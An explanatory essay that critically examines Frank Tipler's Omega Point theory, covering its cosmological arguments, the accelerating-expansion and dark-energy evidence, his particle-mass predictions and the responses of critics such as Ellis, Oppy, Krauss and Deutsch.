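# Scientific criticism of Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory

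## What did Tipler claim, and who answered him?

The Omega Point theory is a speculative account of how the universe ends. Frank Tipler, an American mathematical physicist at Tulane University, presented it to the general public in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). In his account, the universe one day stops expanding and collapses. By then intelligent machines occupy all of it, and they compute faster and faster as it shrinks, so they do an infinite amount of thinking before the end. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point and identified it with God. He also argued that the machines would resurrect everyone who has ever died.

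The philosopher Graham Oppy (2000), in *Colonising the Galaxies*, recalls that Tipler's book came out with enormous fanfare and spent many weeks near the top of the bestseller charts. Most of the scientists and philosophers who reviewed it were hostile, but for different reasons. Some held that the physics is wrong, others that nobody could test the theory, and others that Tipler had written theology in the language of physics. One of these objections could be right and the others wrong, so it helps to separate the argument into its parts before considering the criticisms.

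### Where the theory came from

Tipler, born in Alabama in 1947, received his doctorate from the University of Maryland in 1976 with a thesis on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He studied whether the theory permits paths through spacetime that loop back into their own past, and a hypothetical time machine, the Tipler cylinder, is named after him. The physicist Sean Carroll has no patience with Tipler's later work, but his blog post named after Tipler's book *The Physics of Christianity* (2007) credits Tipler with "pioneering research" on such loops. Tipler also published parts of the Omega Point theory in physics journals before he wrote the popular book. *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation* (1992), in *Physics Letters B*, argued that the standard models with an early burst of very fast expansion limit how complex life can become, and that a closed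 universe need not.

The name "Omega Point" comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who pictured evolution as converging on a final unity of minds. Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, an early statement of nearly the whole theory, acknowledges that the term is Teilhard's and says the connection goes beyond the name. But the mechanisms have little in common. Teilhard thought people would converge because they crowd together on a finite Earth, whereas Tipler's theory requires life to leave the Earth and fill a universe that gravity compresses. Tipler traced his own line of research to the Marxist scientist John Bernal and to "atheistic scientific materialism".

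The more direct ancestor is the final anthropic principle, which Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow proposed in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. The mildest form of the anthropic principle is close to a truism, that observers can only find themselves where conditions permit observers. The final anthropic principle is the much bolder claim that intelligent information processing "must come into existence in the Universe" and that, once it has done so, "it will never die out". Clément Vidal, in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), calls this an embryonic form of the Omega Point theory. Milan Ćirković and Nick Bostrom, in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, object to the word "principle". They argue that a rule for reasoning about observers can arguably be called a principle of method, but a forecast that intelligence lasts forever is a conjecture.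 They also point out that the conjecture allows any particular species to die out, so long as intelligent life continues somewhere.

The conjecture matters because Tipler starts from it rather than from observations showing that the universe will collapse. In the 1989 paper, he assumes that the universe can sustain life for an infinite time, as life experiences it, and then works out what kind of universe that would have to be.

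### The argument, step by step

Tipler's 1994 argument starts from two definitions. He defines a living being as anything that encodes information which natural selection preserves, and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, meaning that it converses as a human does. Under these definitions, a machine can be alive and a person can run on one, so whether life can last forever becomes a question about computing.

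1. The universe is closed: its space has a finite volume and, if nothing like dark energy drives it apart, it eventually stops expanding and collapses. The collapse ends in a final singularity, where density grows without limit and known physics stops applying. Tipler rules out eternal expansion because life would then have to spread its computing over ever larger volumes, and the stretching of space would weaken its signals until a message from one side to the other cost an unlimited amount of energy.

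2. Life spreads through all of this universe in the form of intelligent machines. No human body could survive the heat of the late collapse, so humanity's heirs have to be something else. In 1989 Tipler guessed that computers would reach the human level "probably within a century, certainly within a thousand years". In Oppy's reconstruction, life has filled the universe by some time shortly after it reaches its greatest size.

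3. Life steers the collapse so that no event horizons remain. An event horizon is a boundary across which no signal can ever reach a given observer. In the simplest closed models every observer eventually loses contact with every other, however close, and a mind cannot function if its halves cannot exchange signals. A rare class of closed universes has no such horizons. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, describes how life would produce one: it nudges the collapse so that light can travel right round the universe in one direction, then in another, and it does this again and again without end.

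4. Computation becomes infinite before the end. The energy comes from the collapse itself. Space contracts at different rates in different directions, which makes the radiation hotter along some directions than along others, and the machines run on the difference in temperature.

5. The machines emulate everyone who has lived. An emulation is a computer simulation that reproduces every state of the thing simulated, and Tipler holds that an emulated person is that person. The machines might reconstruct the dead from light that left them long ago, since in a universe without horizons all of it eventually arrives. If that light turned out to be unreadable they could simply run every possible human being. Tipler puts the capacity of a brain at about 10^15 bits, which allows 2^(10^15) possible memories, an absurd number that is still finite.

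6. The final state has the attributes of God. Life has spread everywhere, so it is omnipresent. It controls all matter and energy, so it is omnipotent, and the information it stores has become infinite, which Tipler counts as omniscience.

Tipler uses a construction by the physicist Roger Penrose that attaches a boundary to spacetime and sorts histories by where they end on it. Two histories end at the same boundary point if they can stay in contact until time ends. If no event horizons exist, all histories can stay in contact, so the whole boundary is one point. Tipler calls this point the Omega Point. He also calls it transcendent because it bounds spacetime but is not inside it.

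Tipler's claims about resurrection and God depend on his physics more than the physics depends on them. Without a collapse there is no Omega Point, and Tipler loses the infinite computing power he wanted for the resurrection. But the objection that an emulated person is only a picture of a person gives no reason to doubt the collapse. Someone could also accept every claim about physics and still refuse to call the result God.

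### Endless experience in a finite time

Tipler argues that life can be infinite in a collapsing universe, even though such a universe has only a finite number of years left, because life should be measured in subjective time rather than proper time. An atomic clock records proper time, while Tipler counts subjective time in thoughts, each of which requires at least one bit of processing. In his view, someone who has thought ten times as much as the average person has lived ten times as long.

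Suppose that one second remains, and that the machines carry out a billion steps in the first half of it. They then speed up, fitting another billion into the next quarter of a second, another billion into the next eighth, and so on. After thirty halvings they have done thirty billion steps and have about a billionth of a second left. The time they use never exceeds one second, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. But they complete *n* billion steps after *n* halvings, and *n* has no limit, so a mind running on the machines would never have a last thought.

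All of this depends on the machines doubling their pace each time the remaining time halves, so that steps per second grow as 1/*t*, where *t* is the time remaining. If the pace grew only as 1/√*t*, the machines would complete about 30 per cent fewer steps in each halving than in the one before, and the total would be finite.

Tipler states the requirement in terms of energy. Storing a bit irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, which rises with the temperature. Life can therefore process infinitely many bits only if the integral ∫(*P*/*T*) d*t*, taken from now to the end, is infinite, where *P* is the power available and *T* the temperature. The temperature rises without limit during the collapse, so the power has to rise faster; in the halving example, *P*/*T* must grow as 1/*t*. In his 2007 paper, Tipler says this energy could come from the collapse itself. Gravitational energy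 is negative and becomes more so as the universe shrinks, which frees an equal amount of positive energy while the total stays at zero. He also suggests measuring time by counting each trip of light around the universe as one tick, so that infinitely many ticks occur before the end.

Speed alone is not enough, because a computer with a fixed memory that ran forever would eventually repeat itself, and Tipler does not count endless repetition as endless life. He therefore requires that at least one history run to the end of time, that the processing within its reach be infinite, and that the stored information grow without limit. These three conditions date from the 1980s. Extracts in Internet Infidels' *Tipler*, a longer version of Oppy's critique, show that the book repeats them almost unchanged.

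The time scales are hard to take in. In *Tipler's Physics of Immortality* (1994), a very disappointed review of the book, the programmer John Walker picks out a passage about events between 10^(−10^10) and 10^(−10^123) seconds before the end. Reaching the earlier of those moments means halving one second about 33 billion times. Whether time means anything on such a scale is a question for physics.

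### What Tipler promised and what he believed

On the first page of the book, Tipler writes, "I shall make no appeal, anywhere, to revelation." He relies instead on "the solid results of modern physical science" and tells readers who have lost someone they love that, according to physics, they will live again. Oppy compares this with a passage on page 305, where Tipler writes, "I do not even believe in the Omega Point." Tipler explains that only theoretical beauty supports the theory so far, so he must consider himself an atheist for now. He still gives the theory "a very good chance of being right" and says he will become a theist if evidence confirms it.

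Oppy finds it unclear what attitude Tipler took to his own theory. Tipler had already written in a note to the 1989 paper that he was an atheist and that accepting the theory would be premature. Most likely, he had a hypothesis he very much hoped was true and presented it on the first page as a result.

In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is a problem for Tipler's theory because it requires the universe to collapse. By 2007 Tipler accepted the observation but claimed more than before: "Life's survival follows from the laws of physics." The theory therefore has two versions. In 1994 Tipler described a future that known physics might allow, and in 2007 he described one that he said it requires. An objection to the 2007 version may not apply to the 1994 version.

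### The critics in order

- **1986.** Martin Gardner, a well-known writer on mathematics and pseudoscience, reviews Barrow and Tipler's book and renames their final principle the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, for the sake of the initials. Tipler replies at length. Gardner answers, "I'm speechless," and Vidal, who thought most of Gardner's objections excellent and still unmet, was disappointed in both men.

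- **1994.** The cosmologist George Ellis, who had written a standard work on the structure of spacetime with Stephen Hawking, reviews *The Physics of Immortality* in *Nature* under the title "Piety in the Sky". He calls it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience".

- **1995.** *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, runs a symposium in two parts. Its editor, Philip Hefner, describes the June contributions in his *Editorial* (1995) as positive on the whole. They came from the theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, in *Breaking a Taboo*, and the mathematician Frank Birtel, both of whom Tipler had thanked for comments on his 1989 paper. In September the astronomer Donald York, in *Something to Offend Everyone*, enjoys the book and lists the offence it gives, while the philosopher Hans-Dieter Mutschler, in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, treats it as a "scientistic myth".

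- **1997.** Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, gives Tipler a chapter in *Why People Believe Weird Things*.

- **2000.** Oppy publishes his critique in the philosophy journal *Sophia*.

- **2007.** The physicist Lawrence Krauss reviews Tipler in *New Scientist*, in *More dangerous than nonsense*. His subject is Tipler's new book of that year, *The Physics of Christianity*, which offers physical explanations for Christian miracles and for the image on the Turin shroud. The Skeptics Society's reprint, *Blinded by Science?*, names that book in its opening line. Writers on the Omega Point nevertheless often cite the review, and above all Krauss's remark that calling the book nonsense would be unfair to nonsense, as if he had been reviewing *The Physics of Immortality*.

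## Does the physics allow an Omega Point?

Tipler's scenario requires the universe to collapse, which it might never do. Even if it does, event horizons might divide it into regions that cannot communicate, or the heat might destroy everything capable of storing information. Tipler answered each of these objections, and in papers from 2001 to 2007 he argued that the known laws of physics make an Omega Point inevitable.

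### Will the universe collapse?

When Tipler wrote his book, students learned that the shape of space determines whether the universe will eventually collapse, because gravity slows the expansion and, if space is closed, eventually reverses it. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found instead that the expansion is speeding up. They had observed exploding stars of a type that always reaches about the same brightness, so the fainter a star looks, the farther away it is. The simplest explanation for the acceleration is a cosmological constant, a fixed density of energy in empty space that speeds up the expansion.

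Krauss and Turner explained in *Geometry and Destiny* (1999) that a cosmological constant can keep even a closed universe expanding forever. The expansion slows while the density of matter is more than twice that of the constant. Matter thins out as space grows but the constant does not, so if the universe is still expanding when matter falls below that threshold, it never stops. A universe with 10 per cent more matter than the critical amount, for example, is closed. With matter alone, it would grow to 11 times its present size and then collapse. By then matter would have thinned by a factor of 11³, or about 1,300, so a constant equal to a thousandth of today's matter density would be enough to prevent the collapse. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) puts dark energy at about twice the density of matter, which is some two thousand times the density of the constant in this example.

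The same equations do not guarantee endless expansion either. A negative cosmological constant would make any universe collapse, whatever its shape, and a field that only behaves like a constant could decay later. Krauss and Turner concluded that no set of observations can settle the fate of the universe. James Redford, an online defender of Tipler, wrote in a comment under a 2007 blog post, also titled *The Physics of Christianity*, that this result "greatly helped to strengthen" the Omega Point theory. The result does mean that the acceleration cannot definitively rule out a collapse, but it gives no reason to expect one. It also means that we can no longer infer a collapse from the fact that space is closed.

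Tipler needs the universe to collapse because life's prospects are poor if it keeps expanding. Krauss and Starkman calculated in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that with a cosmological constant, everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies fades from view, its light stretched by another factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years. The constant also fills space with faint radiation at a fixed temperature, and nothing can stay colder than that without spending energy on refrigeration. Even without the constant, they argued, a civilisation can only ever gather a finite amount of energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested that a civilisation could make a finite supply last forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Krauss and Starkman replied that the alarm clocks needed to end each hibernation also use energy and would eventually break.

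Their calculations assume a finite energy supply, so they don't rule out Tipler's scenario of a collapsing universe, in which he expects the supply to grow without limit. They do suggest that he has no alternative if the universe keeps expanding. Tipler agreed in 2007 that endless acceleration would wipe out intelligent life and make his entire theory false.

### Is dark energy fading?

In the early 2000s, Ćirković's survey of research on the far future, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, judged a collapse "highly unlikely". A collapse now looks slightly less unlikely because dark energy may be weakening. Much of the evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 490 million light-years apart than chance would predict. Astronomers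 use this distance as a ruler to measure how fast space was expanding at different times. Three years of DESI data, combined with other measurements, fitted a changing dark energy better than a constant one, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026).

The evidence since then has been mixed. In July 2026, a more precise DESI result shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In September, a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars pointed towards change again (Lea, 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*). The same month, *Study of dynamical dark energy* (2026) put the evidence for change at only around three sigma, which corresponds to about a 1 in 370 chance of a fluke. Physicists usually require five sigma to claim a discovery. The final results of a different survey,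 released in November, do not quite fit the leading theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

Specialists disagree about the DESI result. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was "very convinced" by it. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou noted that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and said he was even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

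Dark energy could also weaken without ever causing a collapse. Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that the expansion is still accelerating. In models in which the universe does collapse, the energy of empty space eventually turns negative. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found a 93.8 per cent preference for such a future, but this figure applies only within one model of dark energy and is not the probability that the universe will collapse. In another model, by Luu, Qiu and Tye, the expansion stops in 11 billion years and the universe ends about 20 billion years from now, according to Space Daily's *After two decades in which standard cosmology favoured endless expansion* (2026).

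Even a confirmed collapse would not be enough for Tipler's theory. By a theorem he cites, a universe can end without event horizons only if its space is finite, and a negative cosmological constant would make an infinite universe collapse as well. It is not yet possible to tell from measurements whether space is finite or infinite. *ΛCDM* (2021), a review of the standard model of cosmology, reports that space is flat to within 0.5 per cent, which is compatible with both an infinite universe and a very large closed one. Tipler also rejected the kind of model that has brought collapse back into discussion, claiming in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* (2001) that he could rule out universes with a negative constant.

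### Steering the collapse

Unless someone intervenes, a collapsing universe almost certainly develops event horizons. The mathematician Malcolm MacCallum showed that among closed universes of the shape Tipler needs, those that end in a single point, as an Omega Point requires, have measure zero. Such an ending is possible but has zero probability, like a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

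Tipler himself cites this result to argue that life is necessary. Barrow had shown that the collapse is chaotic, so tiny differences now become large ones later. Tipler interprets work by the mathematician James Yorke as showing that a chaotic system is likely to reach a state of measure zero only if someone intelligently adjusts it. The adjustments can be small because chaos magnifies them. Tipler also cites the physicist Charles Misner for the claim that removing all the horizons takes infinitely many separate adjustments. Life would therefore have to process an infinite amount of information before the end, which is the conclusion Tipler wanted.

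But chaos magnifies mistakes as well as deliberate adjustments. Someone controlling a chaotic device in a laboratory works from outside it and only has to keep it on course for a while, whereas Tipler's machines are part of the universe they are steering, and horizons would form if they ever stopped. At most, Tipler has shown that an Omega Point requires steering. The chaos theorems don't establish whether anything could do it.

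Tipler does better on black holes. Oppy, in his *Critical Notice* of the book, objects that event horizons seem to exist already, around collapsed stars. But a surface is an event horizon only if no signal ever escapes through it, and nobody can observe the whole future to check. Tipler constructed a mathematical model of a universe that looks just like a closed universe with black holes while it expands, yet has no event horizons. Everything that fell in regains contact with the rest of the universe before the end. Our universe may not be like this, but the model shows that the black holes astronomers observe don't disprove his theory.

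### What could compute at the end?

Oppy also finds it hard to imagine life in conditions that tear apart protons, neutrons and perhaps even quarks. Tipler answers, in a passage that Oppy quotes, that life would store information in "higher and higher energy states". A collapsing universe heats up without limit, so ever higher states become available, and information need not be stored in atoms. This would give the machines enough storage, but it leaves open how they would keep memories distinct, or read them, in radiation hot enough to break down any wall or wire.

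A more basic worry is that physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to make the ordinary notion of time unreliable at about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds, the Planck time. In the halving example, which starts one second before the end, the machines reach the Planck time after about 144 halvings and 144 billion steps, which a laptop might do in a minute or so. The figure of a billion steps per halving was arbitrary, but any finite number would also give a finite total. If the halvings stop at the Planck time, the infinite experience Tipler promised never happens, and the events Walker picked out of the book lie billions of halvings beyond that point.

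Tipler had addressed this two years before the book, in *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation*. In that paper, the unlimited growth in complexity that he expected of life in a closed universe takes place below the Planck length. The result depends on what quantum gravity permits and on a special condition that he named after the physicist John Wheeler, which concerns the quantum state of the whole universe. No experiment has tested either, and the most powerful particle accelerators fall short of the relevant energies by a factor of about 10^15.

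In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model*, a long paper released in 2007, Tipler argued that a consistent theory of quantum gravity already exists. He claimed that Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg and others had found it but "did not realize that they had solved the problem". Most physicists consider the problem unsolved, and until it is solved, nobody can say whether the halvings continue. The Planck time therefore does not prove Tipler wrong, but it weakens his claim to rely on solid results.

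### Tipler's argument from known laws

In later papers, Tipler argues that physics requires an Omega Point, because the accepted laws would contradict one another without it.

1. Quantum mechanics is unitary: the complete state of a system at one time fixes its state at every other time, past as well as future. Information therefore never disappears for good.

2. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly evaporate, and argued that the information inside them is then lost. A black hole as heavy as the Sun needs about 10^65 years. To preserve unitarity, the universe has to end before any black hole finishes evaporating, so it must collapse.

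3. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. In symbols, *I* ≤ 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2), where *E* is the energy and *R* the radius. If the collapse has event horizons, the bound forces the entropy of the universe (roughly, its microscopic disorder) down to zero at the end. The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy cannot fall, so there are no event horizons.

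4. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable if nothing guides it, and the second law requires the universe to move towards more probable states. Life must therefore be present to guide it.

5. The guiding takes infinitely many adjustments, so life survives to the very end and its knowledge grows without limit.

Unitarity is the best established of these premises. Tipler points out that it implies electrons and their antiparticles have exactly matching magnetic properties, which experiments have confirmed to 13 decimal places. Applying unitarity to black holes and the whole universe is an extrapolation, but many physicists accept it.

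Hawking's argument is much less secure. At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists, himself included, do not accept that an evaporating black hole would violate unitarity. Tipler replied that they still have to explain how the information gets out, and that every explanation except his own requires new laws of physics. Hawking himself changed his mind in 2004 and argued in a paper the following year that the information survives, but Redford likewise objects that he could only avoid a collapse by relying on unconfirmed physics.

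This reply requires known physics to cover the whole life of a black hole, which it doesn't. As Ćirković explains, Hawking's calculation is only partly quantum-mechanical, and it breaks down once the black hole has shrunk to about the Planck mass, roughly 0.00002 grams. Some information would still be inside at that stage, and the calculation doesn't determine what happens to it. So Tipler also relies on unconfirmed physics, because he assumes that Hawking's approximation holds where physicists expect it to fail.

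Tipler himself reports a problem with the third step. Bekenstein came to accept a reformulation of his bound by the physicist Raphael Bousso, in which the entropy does not have to vanish near a singularity with horizons. This removes the contradiction with the second law, which was the reason for ruling out horizons. Tipler insists that Bekenstein's original bound is right and Bousso's version is wrong. He may be correct, but he can hardly present the original bound as settled physics when its own author gave it up.

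Ellis, who wrote the hostile review in *Nature*, published one technical paper about the theory, and it concerns the same step. "Life at the end of the universe?", written with David Coule, appeared in *General Relativity and Gravitation* in 1994 as a critical comment on Tipler's 1992 paper. According to Redford, Ellis and Coule argued that the Bekenstein bound violates the second law if the universe collapses with its horizons in place. Redford finds it "deliciously ironic" that two critics should have supplied a reason why the horizons must go. If he describes the paper correctly, the clash between the bound and the second law might mean that the horizons must vanish, or that the bound, in that form, does not apply to a collapsing universe. Bousso's reformulation fits the second reading.

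The fourth step seems to me the weakest.

Tipler grants that a horizonless ending is infinitely improbable without life, but argues that it becomes the most probable ending once life is in control, because life needs it to survive. Needing something does not guarantee getting it, since a species that needs water can still die of thirst. The inference works only if life is assumed to survive, which is what the argument sets out to prove.

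### How would the acceleration end?

If the laws require a collapse, something has to stop the acceleration. In 2007 Tipler proposed a mechanism involving the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives particles their mass. By his calculation, the field acts like an enormous negative cosmological constant, about 10^55 times the density of dark energy. He assumes that a positive constant cancels it exactly when the field is in its lowest state. He argues that the field is not quite in that state because the universe contains more matter than antimatter, and that this leaves a small remainder, which astronomers observe as dark energy.

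Our descendants could then end the acceleration by destroying matter. Turning hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, whereas Tipler's process would release all of it. Life would use the process as its main power source. As a side effect, the Higgs field would fall to its lowest state, the dark energy would vanish, and a closed universe would eventually collapse.

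The proposal depends on a chain of assumptions that few cosmologists share. Tipler acknowledges that most of them reject his account of where the excess of matter came from. In an accelerating universe, our descendants can travel no further than about 10 billion light-years, but matter must be eliminated everywhere. Tipler infers that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region the size of the visible universe, and that all of them will eliminate matter too. Yet earlier in the same paper he cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the chance of intelligence evolving on an Earthlike planet with one-celled life is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. He responds that unitarity works backwards as well as forwards, so the final state of the universe can explain why intelligence evolved. The mechanism meant to make the collapse possible thus relies on the argument that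 the collapse must happen.

### David Deutsch changes his mind

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defended the physics of the Omega Point in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Tipler's website quotes Deutsch's opinion that the theory "deserves to become the prevailing theory of the future of spacetime". Astronomers announced in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) Deutsch called the theory refuted.

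Deutsch's verdict is fair for the 1994 scenario, in which gravity alone halts the expansion. It would be too strong for every possible version, because Krauss and Turner's analysis allows a later collapse and dark energy may be fading. His verdict also implies that Tipler's argument from unitarity did not persuade him. Anyone who accepted that argument would have to expect the acceleration to end, whatever current observations show.

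## Can the theory be tested, or is it pseudoscience?

Tipler has said since the 1980s that his theory makes testable predictions. The first public argument about this came eight years before *The Physics of Immortality*, when Martin Gardner reviewed Barrow and Tipler's book on the anthropic principle in The New York Review of Books. Gardner found each of the book's four anthropic principles more speculative than the last, with the final one "blasting the authors out of science altogether into clouds of metaphysics and fantasy".

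Gardner also doubted that the milder anthropic principles deserved credit for the successes Barrow and Tipler claimed for them. For example, the geologist Thomas Chamberlain reasoned that because the Earth is very old, the Sun must run on something that lasts longer than ordinary fuel, or we would not be here. Gardner agreed that Chamberlain guessed right, but asked whether he had done anything "except apply ordinary reasoning".

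That December, Tipler replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the final principle does make testable predictions. He gave two: the masses of particles must follow a certain mathematical pattern, and the universe must be closed and end in a single point. He also softened the principle. In the book, intelligent life must arise and never dies out, but in the letter the laws of physics merely "permit" it to continue. The softer version is harder to refute, since it would still be true if life died out tomorrow. Tipler also returned Gardner's insult, writing that the real "metaphysics and fantasy" was Gardner's belief in a personal God, which Gardner admitted he could not justify.

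Gardner's entire reply was "I'm speechless." It's a good joke, but it left Tipler's claim about testing unanswered.

The word "pseudoscience" comes from Ellis's 1994 review in *Nature*. In passages that Oppy quotes in *Colonising the Galaxies*, Ellis calls Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience", the product of an imagination "unhampered by the normal constraints of scientific and philosophical discipline". Walker objected only to the word "masterpiece", saying "I don't think it's that good." But Ellis also argues that the heat of the collapse would break up atomic nuclei and make it impossible to store or process information. At least part of his complaint, then, is that the theory is false, and if he is right, Tipler's scenario can be tested against known physics and fails.

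### The predictions

Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, lists six predictions and concedes that the first three are "not very strong or useful". These are that the universe is closed, that it ends in a single point, and that the number of possible particle states keeps growing as the energy rises, but not too fast. Tipler labelled the second "testable (?)" in his 1989 paper and kept the question mark in the book. For the third, he wrote in 1989 that the number of states could grow no faster than the square of the energy, but in 1994 he raised the limit to the cube. The limit applies as the energy goes to infinity, so no experiment could have told the two versions apart.

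The other three predictions are numerical. Particle masses are given in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and 1 GeV is slightly more than the mass of a hydrogen atom. The Hubble constant is the rate at which space is expanding, given in kilometres per second for each megaparsec (3.26 million light-years) of distance.

| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | Measured value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | about 172.5 GeV | Right |
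| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | about 125 GeV | Wrong |
| Hubble constant | 45 or less | 67 to 73, depending on the method | Wrong |
| Density of the universe, as a multiple of the critical density | just above 1 | about 0.3 for matter; 1, to within 0.5 per cent, with dark energy included | Wrong for matter, undecided for the total |
| Temperature variations in the radiation left over from the Big Bang | less than 6 parts in 100,000 | about 1 part in 100,000 | Right, but he already knew the observed value |

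Tipler's prediction of the top quark's mass was a real success. He made it in February 1992, before anyone had found the particle. He also correctly rejected as spurious a possible sighting from 1988–89 that pointed to a mass of 120 GeV. York noted in 1995 that two independent groups at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, had recently confirmed Tipler's value.

Tipler's prediction about the density is harder to judge. He describes the density parameter as a measure of how strongly the mass in the universe is slowing the expansion. By that description he was wrong, because matter supplies only about a third of the critical density. The total is about equal to the critical density only if we add dark energy, and it is too close to that value to show whether space is closed.

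Tipler's prediction of the Higgs boson's mass was off by 95 GeV, nearly five times his stated margin of error. The economist Steven Landsburg pointed out that the prediction was about to fail in The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011), a few months before physicists announced the discovery. One of his readers replied that the prediction was less firm than it looked, since Tipler had lowered it to 190 GeV by 2002, but that figure was also wrong.

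### How the end of time fixes the mass of a quark

It may seem odd that a theory about the end of the universe predicts the mass of a particle at all. Tipler's reasoning went like this:

1. At first, life stores its memories in molecules. The collapse will eventually make the universe too hot for molecules, so life has to move the memories somewhere else in time.

2. Tipler proposes storing them in waves that travel around the whole universe. To set this up, light must circle the universe several times while the temperature stays roughly constant, so something has to slow the collapse.

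3. The cosmological constant could do this, because it pushes space apart. Normally the Higgs field cancels it. Life would weaken the Higgs field by making the universe contract unevenly, and the constant would take over for a while.

4. The heavier the Higgs boson, the more circuits light can make, and the better life's chances. But if the Higgs boson and the top quark are too heavy, the equations of particle physics become unstable. Tipler therefore chose the largest Higgs mass that the equations allow, together with the top quark mass that goes with it.

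The fourth step assumes that the Higgs boson has whatever mass suits life best, and Tipler's only reason for this is his assumption that life survives. The third step is even weaker, because Tipler has disowned it. In a conversation with the science journalist John Horgan, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024), he explains that he had to assume an unusual link between the Higgs field and gravity, and now says, "What nonsense!" The top quark mass, the book's best prediction, came from the same derivation as the Higgs mass, so it too rests on physics that Tipler no longer accepts.

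### Intelligent machines

Tipler also predicted in his 1986 letter that we would be able to build intelligent machines "in the near future". He wrote that Gardner considered such machines a fantasy, which was a little unfair, because Gardner had used the phrase "FAP fantasy" for the whole scenario in which life colonises the universe.

Tipler defines a person as a program that can pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then say which was the human. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people judged it to be the human 73 per cent of the time. Five minutes is a short test, but Tipler deserves credit for expecting such programs when many people didn't.

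The predicted dates are less impressive. "The near future" turned out to mean 39 years. In 1989 Tipler allowed a century or more for machines to reach human-level intelligence, but he told Horgan that he and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030.

### How much does a correct prediction prove?

Oppy argues in *Colonising the Galaxies* that the theory would gain little support even if all its numerical predictions came true. The predictions are all compatible with a universe that has no Omega Point, and none makes an Omega Point particularly likely. Other theories that make the same predictions were more plausible to begin with.

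We can make this precise with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a theory by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Suppose someone gives the Omega Point theory odds of 1 to 10,000. If it is true, the top quark should weigh between 165 and 205 GeV, so we can give that result a probability of 1. By Tipler's own account, experiments up to September 1992 had left only masses between about 110 and 200 GeV. His range covers about two-fifths of that, so a person with no theory might have given the result a probability of 0.4. If we use that as the probability when the theory is false, the odds rise by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5, to 1 to 4,000.

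If the only alternative were a rival theory that predicted the same mass, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change. Tipler's sixth prediction includes an example of this, a particular pattern in the unevenness of the early universe. He acknowledges that inflation, the theory of a very fast early expansion, predicts the same pattern, so finding it can't favour his theory over inflation.

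The calculation has to include the failed predictions too. Suppose the chance of a Higgs mass outside Tipler's range was 5 per cent if the Omega Point theory is true and 80 per cent if it is false. The odds that the theory is true then fall by a factor of 16, to 1 to 64,000, much lower than before the top quark result was counted.

These starting figures are invented, and a defender could choose more favourable ones. A correct prediction that everyone else had given a 1 per cent chance would have raised the theory's odds a hundredfold, but none of Tipler's correct predictions was that unexpected. Even his prediction of intelligent machines doesn't help him much, because people who reject the theory expected them too. Walker, who despised the book, could easily imagine AI exceeding human intelligence within 50 years.

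### Proof and near-certainty

Tipler often writes as if he had much stronger evidence than this. York enjoyed the book enormously, but complained that Tipler uses the word "proof" liberally and then makes clear in the final chapters that the basic theory has yet to be proved. One section, for example, is titled "Proof of the Eternal Life Postulate". According to Oppy, Ellis accused Tipler of false advertising. Oppy sees considerable justice in the charge, because many readers never reach the page where Tipler says he doesn't believe in the Omega Point.

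In 2007, Krauss criticized *The Physics of Christianity* for treating scientific approximations as if they were valid everywhere. Tipler claims, for example, that the standard model of particle physics is complete and exact. Newton's law of gravity shows why this is risky. It is accurate enough to send a probe to Saturn but gives wrong answers near a black hole, and nobody could have learned this by using it only on planets.

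Tipler has a reasonable reply to part of this. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who thought that physicists' usual mistake is not taking their theories seriously enough. In 1948, cosmologists predicted the radiation left over from the Big Bang, but nobody found it until 1965, partly because physicists found it hard to believe that their equations applied to the early universe. Tipler wants them to take the far future just as seriously. This is a good argument for doing the calculations, but astronomers can't check them against evidence from the far future the way they could check the equations for the early universe against its leftover radiation.

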